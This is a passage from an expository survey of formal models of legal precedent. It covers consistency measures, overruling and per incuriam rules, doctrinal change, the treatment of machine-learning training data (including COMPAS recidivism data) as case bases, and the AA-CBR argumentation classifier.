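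Prakken instead defines the degree of consistency through the rate of conflicting pairs. Only one pair conflicts here, which is 11 percent of the nine pairs with opposite outcomes or 7 percent of all 15 pairs, so anyone who reports this rate should say which pairs they counted.

A third measure is the smallest number of cases one must delete to make the rest consistent. Here it is one, since deleting either (35, 5) or (40, 3) removes the only conflict.

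Two variations show what these numbers leave out. The first adds a seventh case, an 18-year-old with 20 offenses recorded as low risk, probably because of a typing error. The second is a case base of 50 people, ranging from a 20-year-old with no offenses to a 69-year-old with 49, with one more offense for each year of age. Each person appears twice, once as low risk and once as high risk.

| Measure | Six cases | With the 18-year-old | 50 people recorded twice |
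|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent cases | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Conflicting pairs, among those with opposite outcomes | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 50 of 2,500 (2%) |
| Fewest deletions | 1 | 2 | 50 |

The 18-year-old contradicts all three high-risk cases, so one bad record cuts the consistency percentage by more than half. Someone who saw only the 29 percent figure might conclude that the judgments were mostly arbitrary. The number of deletions rises only from one to two, which describes the problem better. The pair rate, by contrast, can understate inconsistency. In the last column, every case has a twin with the opposite outcome, yet only 2 percent of the pairs conflict, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of cases.

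The deletion count doesn't measure how much depends on which cases are deleted. In the original example, a 38-year-old with four offenses is forced to be low risk if we delete (40, 3), and high risk if we delete (35, 5). Deletion also affects people about whom the cases did not conflict. Without (35, 5), a 42-year-old with five offenses is no longer forced to be low risk, although no case contradicted that judgment. Courts often settle such conflicts by rank and date, and *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models this formally. Peters and colleagues use labeled examples to justify the outputs of machine learning systems. They prefer to keep all the examples, because deleting some weakens the justifications and makes them less transparent.

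### How far to trust a single precedent

Peters and colleagues instead give each precedent a score between 0 and 1 for its authoritativeness, meaning how far the rest of the case base supports citing it. In a consistent case base, a precedent shows that cases like this one always have a certain outcome, but with authoritativeness the claim becomes that they usually do. Peters and colleagues try several formulas and prefer to cite precedents with high scores. The simplest formula, which Prakken also gives, is the share of all the cases to which a precedent applies that had the same outcome as the precedent.

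Besides itself, (35, 5) applies to (45, 4), which agrees with it, and (40, 3), which does not, so its authoritativeness is 1/2. The case (40, 3) also scores 1/2, because (35, 7) agrees with it and (35, 5) does not. The scores therefore don't show which of the two is the mistake. The other four precedents apply only to themselves, so they have no score. If each precedent were counted as a success for itself, these four would get a perfect 1 without having been tested.

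A score also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on, since one agreement out of one looks the same as a hundred out of a hundred. Morello and colleagues therefore replace the score with a probability distribution that narrows as a precedent applies to more cases.

A more serious problem is that the mistaken record of the 18-year-old, the worst in the case base, now looks more authoritative than two good ones. As a low-risk precedent, it applies to all six other people, because they are all older and have fewer offenses. Three of them are low risk, so it scores 1/2. The sensible high-risk precedents (30, 2) and (35, 7) apply only to the 18-year-old, who is recorded as low risk, so they both score 0. Morello and colleagues note a similar effect in balanced case bases, where a precedent so weak that it applies to everything will be right about half the time.

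### What the record leaves out

Incomplete records can hide what Van Woerkom calls "an inconsistency waiting to happen" from the consistency percentage. His thesis gives an abstract example that can be translated into trade secret law. In one case, the defendant deceived the plaintiff, who won despite having disclosed the secret. The record omits whether there was a bribe or whether the product could be reverse engineered. In another case, the plaintiff lost because the product could be reverse engineered, although the defendant had bribed an employee. This record omits whether there was deception or disclosure. Neither case forces the outcome of the other, so both count as consistent. But if a third dispute has all four facts, the precedents force both outcomes.

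Missing information can also create apparent conflicts. Perhaps the 40-year-old with three offenses had a drug problem and the 35-year-old with five did not. If the record includes the drug problem as a factor for high risk, the two judgments no longer conflict. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that missing features like this are the most likely reason the scores of a real risk assessment program look so inconsistent.

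Adding enough details can make almost any case base consistent. If each person has a feature that favors their outcome and that nobody else has, no case contradicts another, and every measure of conflict shows none. But the precedents then have very little force, because each applies only to a new person who has the same unusual feature.

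## Overruling, court rank and change over time

When precedents conflict, lawyers ask which courts decided them and when. The models described so far record neither. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, add both. They start with two decided trade secret cases and a new one:

| Factor | Favors | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
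| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | | yes | yes |
| Product reverse engineerable | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | | yes |
| Winner | | plaintiff | defendant | |

Under the result model, Case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, who has the same strength and the same two weaknesses as the plaintiff in Case 1 and was also deceived. But Case 2 forces a win for the defendant, who has the same strength as the defendant in Case 2 and also benefits from the disclosure. The two precedents also contradict each other, since the plaintiff in Case 2 had a stronger claim than the plaintiff in Case 1 but lost.

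Now suppose the UK Supreme Court decided Case 1 and later Case 2, and Case 3 comes before the High Court, a lower court. In this model the Supreme Court's own decisions do not bind it, so its decision in Case 2 overruled Case 1. That leaves only Case 2 as a precedent, so the High Court must find for the defendant.

### Which courts bind which

Vertical stare decisis is a court's duty to follow higher courts, and horizontal stare decisis is its duty to follow its own earlier decisions. According to *The Circumstances of Change*, the distinction arose when courts began to identify circumstances in which they could depart from their own wrong decisions, but were careful not to suggest that lower courts could do the same.

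The model needs a list of courts, a ranking, and a record of whose decisions bind whom. In its simplified version of England and Wales, the Supreme Court binds every court except itself. The Court of Appeal and the High Court bind themselves and the courts below them, and the county courts bind nobody. The main definitions are:

- A precedent for a new case is an earlier case that is relevant to it. The model works with any test of relevance, including the result model's.
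- A precedent can bind only if its court has authority over the court hearing the new case.
- A court overrules a precedent by deciding a later case, to which the precedent is relevant, the other way. It can do this to a lower court's decision, or to its own if its own decisions do not bind it.
- A decision is *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care") if it went against a binding precedent and the court had no equally authoritative precedent on its side. Such a decision cannot overrule anything. The court that made it may later ignore it, but lower courts may not.
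- If binding precedents still conflict, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

Applied to Case 3 in the High Court, these definitions give different answers depending on who decided the two precedents:

| Case 1 (plaintiff won) | Case 2 (defendant won) | Effect | Winner of Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, earlier | Supreme Court, later | Case 2 overrules Case 1 | defendant |
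| Supreme Court, earlier | Court of Appeal, later | Case 2 is per incuriam, and Case 1 has the higher rank | plaintiff |
| Court of Appeal, earlier | Court of Appeal, later | Case 2 is per incuriam but still binds the High Court | defendant |
| Supreme Court, same week | Supreme Court, same week | neither takes precedence | either |

In the third row, the High Court has to follow the mistaken decision because it is more recent. If the plaintiff appeals, the Court of Appeal may ignore its own mistake. That leaves Case 1, so the plaintiff wins. The same precedents therefore force opposite outcomes in the two courts. This follows from a rule that English courts have applied, as in *Cassell v Broome*, where the Court of Appeal had to follow a House of Lords decision even if it was per incuriam. Without this rule, lower courts could escape any decision they disliked by calling it careless.

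### Chains of decisions

Whether a precedent still binds can depend on a chain of other decisions. Suppose the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court decision but ignores a binding Supreme Court precedent. The overruling is per incuriam, so the High Court decision binds again. But a decision that seems to ignore a binding precedent is not per incuriam if another court had already overruled that precedent. The definition of per incuriam is therefore recursive, and a program has to work through the whole chain.

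The 2025 paper illustrates this with six relevant precedents for a new case in the High Court, of which the plaintiff won four and the defendant two. Two of the six, one for each side, come from county courts and do not bind the High Court. The Supreme Court has overruled one of the plaintiff's wins. Another of the plaintiff's wins is a High Court decision that ignored the overruling case, so the High Court may disregard it. This leaves one precedent for each side, and the defendant wins because the one in the defendant's favor comes from the higher court, although a simple count of all six would have favored the plaintiff.

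In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio and colleagues prove that if at least one precedent binds and no two cases have the same date, the rule always gives exactly one answer. They also prove that, under the result model's test of relevance, if the highest-ranking binding precedents conflict, at least one of them is per incuriam. But the rule may then select the mistaken one, as the third row of the table shows.

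Both papers aim to help check machine learning programs that predict court decisions. They build on *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), which proved that a case base is consistent exactly when it can be reproduced by a classifier that covers every fact situation and respects a fortiori reasoning. No such classifier can reproduce both Case 1 and Case 2 from their factors alone.

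### Stricter rules for lower courts

Di Florio and colleagues apply the same test of relevance at every court level. In Gabriel Broughton's *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* (2019), higher courts' decisions bind lower courts more strictly than a court's own decisions bind it. According to Di Florio and colleagues, the paper uses a strict model for lower courts, in which a precedent binds whenever its stated reason applies to the new case.

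Suppose Jack and Jo hire a babysitter, and the only precedent is Jo's decision that Emma could stay up because she was nine. Max, who is twelve, has not done his homework. Jack is Jo's equal, so he may distinguish her decision and send Max to bed. The babysitter may not distinguish it and must let Max stay up to watch TV, because Jo's reason applies to him.

A strict vertical rule fits some legal systems better than others. According to the PhilArchive abstract of Randy Kozel's *The Scope of Precedent*, American lower federal courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad pronouncements. In England, the Court of Appeal could distinguish decisions of the House of Lords, a freedom the rule would take away.

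The two approaches also treat violations of the vertical constraint differently. In Broughton's model, a single violation in the case base means that the precedents can no longer force a decision in any new case. Di Florio and colleagues classify the offending case as per incuriam, so the other precedents can still force decisions. Their approach is more practical for a large legal system, where some lower court will almost certainly have made a mistake.

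### What overruling removes

In the reason model, overruling a precedent removes it from the case base along with every priority derived from it. Mullins contrasts this with restrictive reinterpretation, which adds conditions to a precedent's rule but preserves its outcome.

In the six-factor example used for Horty's models, overruling a precedent reopens more fact situations than narrowing its rule. The plaintiff won c1 because of the defendant's deception, and this precedent alone settled 16 of the 64 possible fact situations. If a later court narrows the rule of c1 to deception plus security measures, c1 still settles eight of them. If the court overrules c1 instead, all 16 are open again.

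The overruling decision then becomes a precedent itself. Suppose the court faced the same facts as in c1 and found for the defendant because the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Of the 16 situations in which the plaintiff previously had to win, the defendant must now win four, and the other 12 are undecided. Most people affected by the change therefore do not know which side would win until more cases are decided.

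A precedent can also become harder to narrow over time. Mullins imagines a court that lets a passenger fly with a leashed dog because it is an assistance animal. A second court gives the same reason for admitting an unleashed assistance dog that has its own ticket. A third court wants to limit the first decision to leashed dogs. Mullins considers requiring courts to change a rule in the same way in all related cases, meaning those with the same rule and at least one shared factor for the losing side. Under this requirement, the third court cannot add a leash condition to the rule, because the second dog was not leashed.

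Each new application of a rule can therefore eliminate some ways of narrowing it. Mullins is inclined to see this as a demand for coherence rather than a strict prohibition. A court could still narrow the first decision alone without implying that either case was wrongly decided, but it would struggle to justify doing so.

### Gradual change

Legal doctrine can change a great deal without any court overruling a precedent. The classic example comes from Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer was generally not liable to people injured by its products unless they had a contract with it. New York courts made an exception for objects that were dangerous in themselves, and the exception grew:

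| Year | Case | Object | Maker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Thomas v. Winchester | mislabeled poison | yes |
| 1870 | Loop v. Litchfield | wheel for a circular saw | no |
| 1873 | Losee v. Clute | steam boiler | no |
| 1882 | Devlin v. Smith | scaffold | yes |
| 1909 | Statler v. Ray | steam coffee urn | yes |
| 1916 | MacPherson v. Buick | car with a defective wheel | yes |

By 1916, the exception covered anything that was likely to injure people if its maker was careless, and little remained of the original rule.

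Whether a formal model shows this change depends on its factors. If "inherently dangerous" is a factor, the six decisions are consistent, because the maker was liable whenever the factor was present. The model doesn't show the change because it occurred in the courts' judgments about which objects were dangerous, and those judgments are inputs to the case base. If the factors describe the objects instead, the boiler and urn decisions appear to contradict each other, since both objects were steam vessels that exploded. To avoid the contradiction, an encoder would have to find a difference between the boiler and the urn or let the later decision prevail.

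Other researchers try to explain such changes through the values behind the factors. Bart Verheij has formalized a development in tort law this way. *Accommodating Change* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) examines how to update an existing model of case law as new cases arrive and social values shift. It builds on work by Berman and Hafner, who looked for signs that courts were about to refine or abandon a precedent.

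New cases can add comparisons to a ranking of values that no court has made before, which contradicts nothing. They can also reverse an earlier comparison, and then the model needs a reason to prefer the newer one. The wild animal cases show why dates alone are a poor reason. *Ghen v. Rich* (1881) reverses the ranking that Bench-Capon and Sartor's theory draws from *Young v. Hitchens* (1844). Treating the two cases as part of the same legal system and letting the later one prevail suggests that judges had come to care less about preventing lawsuits. But adding a factor for whaling custom removes the conflict, so values need not have changed.

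*Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (1995), by Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman, presents a method for detecting such change automatically. They applied it to American bankruptcy cases about whether debtors had proposed their repayment plans in good faith. A program processed the cases in chronological order and learned a decision tree, a kind of flowchart that sorts cases by their features, updating it after each case. Rissland and Friedman measured how much the tree's structure changed at each update. They took sustained instability as a sign that the concept was drifting, and the method found drift in the meaning of good faith.

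The method has an advantage over the reconstructions above because it does not require anyone to say in advance what changed. But a decision tree learned from a small number of cases can change considerably when one more is added, so instability is weak evidence of change unless it persists. Even persistent drift may not mean that judges changed their standards, since debtors may have started proposing different kinds of plans.

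### When overruling is justified

These models derive the consequences of overruling but take the decision to overrule as given. *When Precedents Clash* marks each case to show whether the court was free to overrule itself. The UK Supreme Court, for example, usually sits in a larger panel when it overrules itself. The marker does not represent the court's reasons for overruling.

The models also infer overruling from outcomes alone. If the Supreme Court decides against one of its own relevant precedents, the 2025 model treats the precedent as overruled, even though the court may have overlooked it or distinguished it because of an unrecorded fact. A lower court's decision can count as per incuriam even if the judge discussed the binding precedent at length and openly refused to follow it.

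Actual tests for overruling require more. *Horizontal Stare Decisis* describes the Colorado Supreme Court's test. Someone who wants the court to overturn a decision must clearly convince it both that the decision was wrong or has become unsound and that overturning it will do more good than harm.

The reason model cannot represent the claim that a precedent was wrong, because precedents are its only source of priorities. Theories based on values do somewhat better, since they can be used to identify a decision that fits badly with the others. But such a decision isn't necessarily wrong, since it may be the first in a better line of cases.

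Drift detection could help show that a decision has become unsound, at least in the sense that courts no longer decide similar cases that way. Counting the fact situations that an overruling would unsettle gives a rough idea of the disruption, but not of the harm, which depends on how many people have made plans that rely on the precedent. One of the 12 situations left undecided above might never occur, while another might describe thousands of contracts. *Horizontal Stare Decisis* criticizes Colorado's leading cases for not discussing this reliance.

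A precedent can also lose authority without being overruled. American federal courts of appeals disagree about what to do when a later Supreme Court decision undermines one of their precedents but does not clearly overrule it. Some allow an ordinary three-judge panel to abandon the precedent, while others require a hearing before the full court. In Di Florio and colleagues' models, a precedent is either overruled or not, so the models cannot represent one that is still binding but that judges have good reason to doubt.

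## The COMPAS data: machine learning examples treated as precedents

The trade secret programs used fewer than 200 cases, which people had to read and code by hand. Machine learning datasets are much larger. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually learns from a table in which each row lists one example's features and a label giving the right answer. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) treat each row as a precedent, with the features as its facts and the label as its outcome. One can then defend a classifier's output by citing rows, as a lawyer cites cases, and check whether thousands of labels contradict each other.

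### Citing a customer

The method needs the training data, the classifier's output, and which outcome each feature favors, but not access to the classifier's internal workings. If a training row with the same outcome forces the output, the method shows that row. Otherwise it cites a row with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible, and tries to explain the differences away.

Prakken gives the example of a company that wants to know which customers will leave. The classifier predicts that John will stay, and the program defends this in three steps:

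1. It cites Maria, who stayed. Like John, she had recently visited the company's website.
2. An imagined opponent points out that Maria had also downloaded software, which John has not, and that John did not reply to the last mailing.
3. The program answers that John downloaded a brochure, so he too has shown interest in the products. He also contacted the help desk, so he too has kept in touch.

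The two answers are CATO's substitution and cancellation. The opponent may also cite customers who left, but van Woerkom proves that such counterexamples never change who wins. The defense succeeds exactly when Maria's row forces the outcome or when John's better values make up for his worse ones.

The defense of an output therefore depends on which differences can make up for others. Prakken and Ratsma leave this open, and even let the program dismiss a difference without naming anything that makes up for it. The program can therefore defend every output, including the wrong ones. If the classifier had predicted that John would leave, the program could have cited a customer who left and dismissed the differences in the same way.

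*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) adds rankings of features. One set of features can make up for another only if it ranks higher. Experts can supply the rankings, or a program can estimate them by learning rules that divide the data into contexts and then measuring how much each feature contributes to the classifier's outputs in each context. *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) illustrates the idea with an attack that a classifier has labeled as terrorism. The attack caused three casualties, compared with 15 in the precedent, but the weapons were simpler, which in this example points to terrorism rather than organized crime. If weapons rank above casualties, the simpler weapons make up for the lower number of casualties.

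This kind of ranking doesn't account for the size of a difference, so the weapons would make up for a gap of 12 casualties as easily as a gap of one. Van Woerkom raises a related objection to the original method, which uses only the new case's values to determine which differences make up for others. If a 50-year-old's criminal record makes up for being five years older than the person in the precedent, it also makes up for being 30 years older.

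Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that these justifications show only the assumptions under which one could defend the classifier's output. Their method has no access to the classifier's reasoning, so it cannot describe how the classifier works. The assumptions are still useful to someone who wants to challenge a prediction. For example, the comparison with Maria is weak if a brochure is a poor substitute for a software download. Estimating the rankings from the classifier's outputs ties the justification a little more closely to the classifier, but the classifier may never have compared John with anyone.

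### Which way a feature points

Prakken and Ratsma set each feature's direction by its correlation with the outcome. Van Woerkom and three coauthors instead use logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together. The change raised the share of consistent rows from 59 to 96 percent in data on a fictional phone company's 7,010 customers. They take this as a sign that regression works better.

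The labels may conflict less simply because the rows have so little bearing on each other. The number of landmarks, meaning cases whose outcome no other case forces, also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009. With the new directions, six rows in seven get no support from any other row.

Some features have no fixed direction. In another dataset, about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in the hospital, the hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an inpatient and far away if the spouse is an outpatient. The labels of the nearly 100,000 rows follow an exact rule, but only 71 percent of the rows are consistent when the directions come from correlation, and 49 percent when they come from regression. The two methods disagree only about distance, for which both find an effect close to zero. When the researchers removed distance, patient type and sex, and relabeled the rows by the remaining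 conditions, the data became fully consistent. A low percentage can therefore result from wrongly assumed directions, even when every label follows the rule.

### People who reoffended

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published data on people the program had scored in Broward County, Florida, including who committed a new crime within two years. ProPublica alleged that the scores were racially biased. Other researchers found serious flaws in its analysis, but the data remain in wide use.

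Van Woerkom and his coauthors first tested these actual outcomes using six features: age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody, and the number of earlier offenses. Removing duplicates left 5,873 rows. Only 473 of them, or 8 percent, were consistent.

The case base has 88 landmarks, and these force everything that the full set forces. If one case forces the outcome of a second, it also forces whatever the second one forces, so the second adds nothing. Two of the landmarks do most of the damage:

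| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 23 | 49 |
| Sex | male | female |
| Charge | felony | misdemeanor |
| Days in jail | 70 | 0 |
| Days in custody | 70 | 0 |
| Earlier offenses | 11 | 0 |
| Rows with the opposite outcome that this case contradicts | 1,765 | 2,296 |

Almost everyone would have guessed the opposite outcomes for these two people. Because the young man did not reoffend, the model forces the same outcome for everyone who is at least 23 and whose record is no worse than his on any feature. Because the woman reoffended, it forces that outcome for everyone aged 49 or younger, since nobody can have a better record than hers. Together, the two cases contradict 4,061 rows, three quarters of all inconsistent rows. Deleting both would not necessarily make all of these rows consistent, because other outliers may also contradict them.

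The model's very poor fit is unsurprising, because precedent can bind only someone who makes a decision, and nobody decided these outcomes on the basis of earlier ones. When a 49-year-old woman with no prior record reoffends, younger people with long records are under no obligation to do the same. Precedent could constrain judgments about risk, however, since someone who rates this woman as high risk would have a hard time explaining why a younger man with ten earlier offenses is low risk.

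To test this, the researchers reduced the data to age and earlier offenses, which left 1,342 distinct rows, 4 percent of them consistent. They then replaced the actual outcomes with the judgments of a simple rule, which another team's algorithm had originally found in the COMPAS data. Under this rule, a person is high risk in any of three situations:

- The person is aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offenses.
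- The person has more than three earlier offenses.

Everyone else is low risk. With these labels and without duplicates, the dataset had 907 rows and was 100 percent consistent.

This confirms that the low figure came from the outcomes, not the two features. But the rule never treats a younger person or one with more offenses as a lower risk, so its judgments could not have contradicted each other. Human judges might be much less consistent. Van Woerkom suggests testing this on a published set of bail decisions from Pennsylvania.

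### Six cases that stand for 907

The relabeled data have only six landmarks, so one can read off everything the 907 rows require:

| Landmark | Judgment | Who else must get the same judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Age 21, one offense | low risk | anyone 21 or older with at most one |
| Age 24, three offenses | low risk | anyone 24 or older with at most three |
| Age 20, no offenses | high risk | anyone 20 or younger |
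| Age 23, two offenses | high risk | anyone 23 or younger with at least two |
| Age 68, four offenses | high risk | anyone 68 or younger with at least four |
| Age 75, five offenses | high risk | anyone 75 or younger with at least five |

A 70-year-old with four offenses is high risk under the rule, but none of these precedents forces that judgment. The oldest person with exactly four offenses was 68, and the 75-year-old had five.

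A case base is complete if it forces an outcome for every possible fact situation. A case base that is both complete and consistent gives exactly one answer each time, so it can serve as a classifier by itself. But if ages and offenses have no upper limit, no finite case base can be complete. Whatever the precedents are, imagine a person who is one year older than the oldest high-risk precedent and has one more offense than any low-risk precedent:

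- No high-risk precedent forces a judgment, because this person is older than all of them.
- No low-risk precedent forces one either, because this person has more offenses than any of them.

For the six landmarks above, this person is 76 and has four offenses. Adding a precedent with those facts only moves the gap to age 77.

A limit on one feature is enough to make the case base complete. Suppose the records group everyone aged 100 or older as "100+". One high-risk precedent with that age and four offenses then covers everyone with four or more. The complete case base has five landmarks, because the new precedent makes those aged 68 and 75 superfluous.

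Van Woerkom and his coauthors automated this kind of repair. A program searches for an undecided fact situation, labels it according to the known rule, adds it to the case base, and repeats until it finds no more. For the hospital benefit without its three troublesome features, this produced a complete and consistent case base with just 19 landmarks. In practice there is usually no known rule, so a person would have to supply the labels.

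A complete set of precedents is of little use if it is inconsistent. In a version of the benefit data that keeps mostly the troublesome features, the precedents force a refusal in every possible situation, even those where the pensioner is entitled to the benefit.

### What COMPAS itself decided

Because the program's own scores are judgments, one would expect them to be more consistent than the actual outcomes. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested them on 11,671 rows. They used the hierarchical model with dimensions from the ice cream example, so precedents set a minimum and a maximum for each new score. The features were age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, earlier offenses, and whether the person had a partner. With directions set by hand, between 0 and 7 percent of the scores were consistent, depending on which score they tested and how finely they divided it.

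COMPAS may be less arbitrary than this suggests, because the program also uses information that ProPublica requested but did not get, including a measure of drug problems. Two scores can seem to contradict each other simply because the data leave out such a feature, as with the 40-year-old and the 35-year-old in the earlier example.

Van Woerkom's thesis gives a stronger reason to suspect missing information. It proves that scores from a weighted sum are always fully consistent if the data include every input and each input is assigned the right direction, because the total cannot fall when every input moves toward higher risk. The company behind COMPAS describes its violent crime score as a weighted sum of five inputs, three of which are missing from ProPublica's data. A fuller dataset from other researchers still lacks some inputs, and the consistency of the unrounded scores was again 0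 percent.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have argued that the scores do not depend linearly on age, which the company disputes. Nonlinearity alone would not explain the result, because a score that falls steeply with age at first and slowly later is still consistent as long as it never rises. Missing features therefore remain the most likely cause, though the percentage alone cannot rule out that the program is itself inconsistent.

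COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. The researchers had more or less all the inputs relevant to this recommendation for about 12,000 people. The program computes a raw score and converts it to a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 relative to a comparison group. The supervision levels were 100 percent consistent with deciles as inputs and 84 percent consistent with raw scores, or 81 percent in the later thesis.

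This is the wrong way around. Deciles are coarser than raw scores, so people who differed slightly now look the same and more precedents apply to each of them. That can create new conflicts but cannot remove old ones. Two men in the data show what went wrong:

| | First man: raw | First man: decile | Second man: raw | Second man: decile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | 21 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
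| Any new crime | 0.14 | 7 | 0.11 | 8 |
| New violent crime | −0.95 | 9 | −1.21 | 8 |
| Supervision level | 3 | | 4 | |

The second man's raw scores are all lower than the first man's, but his supervision level is higher, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if deciles are used, because his decile score for risk of any new crime is higher than the first man's. But his raw score of 0.11 cannot rank above the first man's 0.14 if both men are compared with the same group.

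The 2024 study called this an error in the data that had apparently gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny. Van Woerkom's thesis explains it better, by proposing that COMPAS used several comparison groups. The thesis reconstructs these groups by linking every two people whose conversions contradict each other, then sorting everyone so that no group contains a linked pair. One group was enough for the violent crime score, but the other two scores needed three each. Some of the groups were more than 99.5 percent male, although the method had no information about sex, so COMPAS probably used separate groups for men. Sex cannot be the only basis for the groups, since the two people in the table are both men.

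Either way, the finding affects the many studies, including ProPublica's, that compare deciles across the whole dataset, because a 7 from one group may represent a higher raw score than an 8 from another.

### Fitness to drive

The Dutch driving license office decides whether people with medical conditions are fit to drive. It did not want machine learning, because it needed decisions that it could explain. For a master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, Joep Nouwens tested whether past decisions could help. Prakken reports that the case base had 15,843 cases with 123 dimensions, such as eyesight and epileptic seizures. Nouwens used 80 percent of the cases as precedents and tried to predict the rest in four ways:

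| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow the most similar past case | 92% |
| Follow forced outcomes, otherwise predict "fit" | 70% |
| Follow forced outcomes, otherwise predict "unfit" | 64% |
| Follow forced outcomes, otherwise the most similar past case | 91% |

"Otherwise" covers cases in which the precedents force neither outcome and those in which they force both. Prakken does not say how many there were, but the two fixed defaults allow an estimate. A case left to the default is predicted correctly under exactly one of them, while a case that the precedents decide correctly is predicted correctly under both. The two accuracies add up to 134 percent, so if the precedents were always right, they decided 34 percent of the test cases and left 66 percent to the default. If they were right nine times out of ten, they decided about 42 percent.

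The precedents left so many cases open because there were 123 dimensions. If the office found someone fit, that precedent does not constrain its decision about a person with even one additional minor complaint.

The last method makes the same predictions as plain similarity matching when the precedents don't determine the outcome, so it must have lost its percentage point in the cases where they do. Outliers may be the reason. An odd decision can force the outcome for people who have little in common with the person it concerned, as the two outliers did in the COMPAS data. With similarity matching, it affects only drivers who closely match that person.

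With either method, the office can show the applicant a past case. The most similar case may differ in a way that should change the decision. A precedent that forces the outcome is a better explanation, when one exists, because none of the recorded differences can be a reason to decide otherwise.

In their 2026 paper, Peters and colleagues turned the method for defending outputs into a classifier. Their program looks for a defense of each outcome and, unlike the original method, must give a reason for dismissing differences. If it can defend neither outcome or both, it predicts whichever is more common in the data. They found it comparable to decision trees on some tasks. Accuracy is a weak test, because in two of their four datasets the more common outcome makes up 92 and 95 percent of the rows. A program that could never defend either outcome would always predict the more common one and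 be right that often. Peters and colleagues therefore also report measures that are less sensitive to this imbalance.

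## AA-CBR: an argumentation graph used as a classifier

AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, is another classifier based on arguments from precedents. It has a default outcome and uses precedents to determine whether to depart from it. Researchers in London and Tokyo published it in 2016. Unlike Horty's models, it always gives exactly one answer.

### Building the graph

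Abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, represents only which arguments attack which, not what they say. To build the grounded set of acceptable arguments, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. One then accepts any argument whose every attacker is attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If the only attacks are C on B and B on A, the grounded set contains C and A. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, it contains neither.

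Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, use past cases as the arguments. Each has a set of features and one of two outcomes, and these rules determine the attacks:

- The graph starts with a default case, which has no features and the default outcome.
- A precedent attacks a case with the opposite outcome if it has all of that case's features and at least one more.
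- It does not attack if another precedent with the attacker's outcome lies between the two, with more features than the target and fewer than the attacker.
- The new case attacks every precedent that has a feature the new case lacks. This removes the precedent from the dispute.

The new case gets the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded set, and the opposite outcome if it is not.

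In their example, Bob wants to rent out a small room with its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. He hopes to charge between £800 and £900 a month, so the default is "in range". The case base has four rooms:

| Features of past room | Rent | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | outside range | the default |
| Small, own bathroom | in range | the plain small room |
| Small, open-plan | in range | the plain small room |
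| Small, own bathroom, open-plan | outside range | both in-range rooms |

Bob's room has every feature in the table, so all four precedents stay in the dispute. Nothing attacks the room with three features, so it belongs to the grounded set. It attacks both in-range rooms and so defends the plain small room. The plain small room attacks the default, which is left undefended, so Bob's price is outside the range. Without the room with three features, either in-range room would have successfully defended the default.

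A dispute tree explains the answer as an exchange between a proponent, who defends the default, and an opponent:

- Proponent: By default, the rent is in range.
  - Opponent: The rent for a small room was outside the range.
    - Proponent: The rent for a small room with its own bathroom was in range.
      - Opponent: The rent for a small room with its own bathroom in an open-plan flat was outside the range.

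The proponent could cite the small open-plan room instead, but the opponent's last reply would defeat that too.

### Features without a side

Bob's four precedents would contradict each other in Horty's models. An open-plan layout brings a plain small room into the range but takes a small room with its own bathroom out of it. Horty's models assign each factor to one side, so they would allow only one of these changes, whichever side "open-plan" favoured. AA-CBR doesn't assign features to sides, so it can record both. In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024) point out that this suits medicine, where blood pressure can be too high or too low. AA-CBR can also represent a runner who stays home when it is hot but goes out when it is hot and raining.

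A drawback of AA-CBR is that only a precedent can create an exception. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) describes a legal system whose default is "not guilty" and whose only precedent is a conviction for homicide. The next defendant killed someone in self-defense. AA-CBR predicts a conviction, because no earlier case mentions self-defense. Bob's gym has no effect on his result for the same reason. In Horty's models, self-defense is a new factor for the defendant, so the court is free to acquit.

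AA-CBR also misses some a fortiori conclusions. In the precedent c1 from the six-factor example, a deceived plaintiff who had taken security measures won despite two weaknesses. A new plaintiff with the same strengths and neither weakness must win under both of Horty's models. But AA-CBR discards c1 because the new case lacks two of c1's features.

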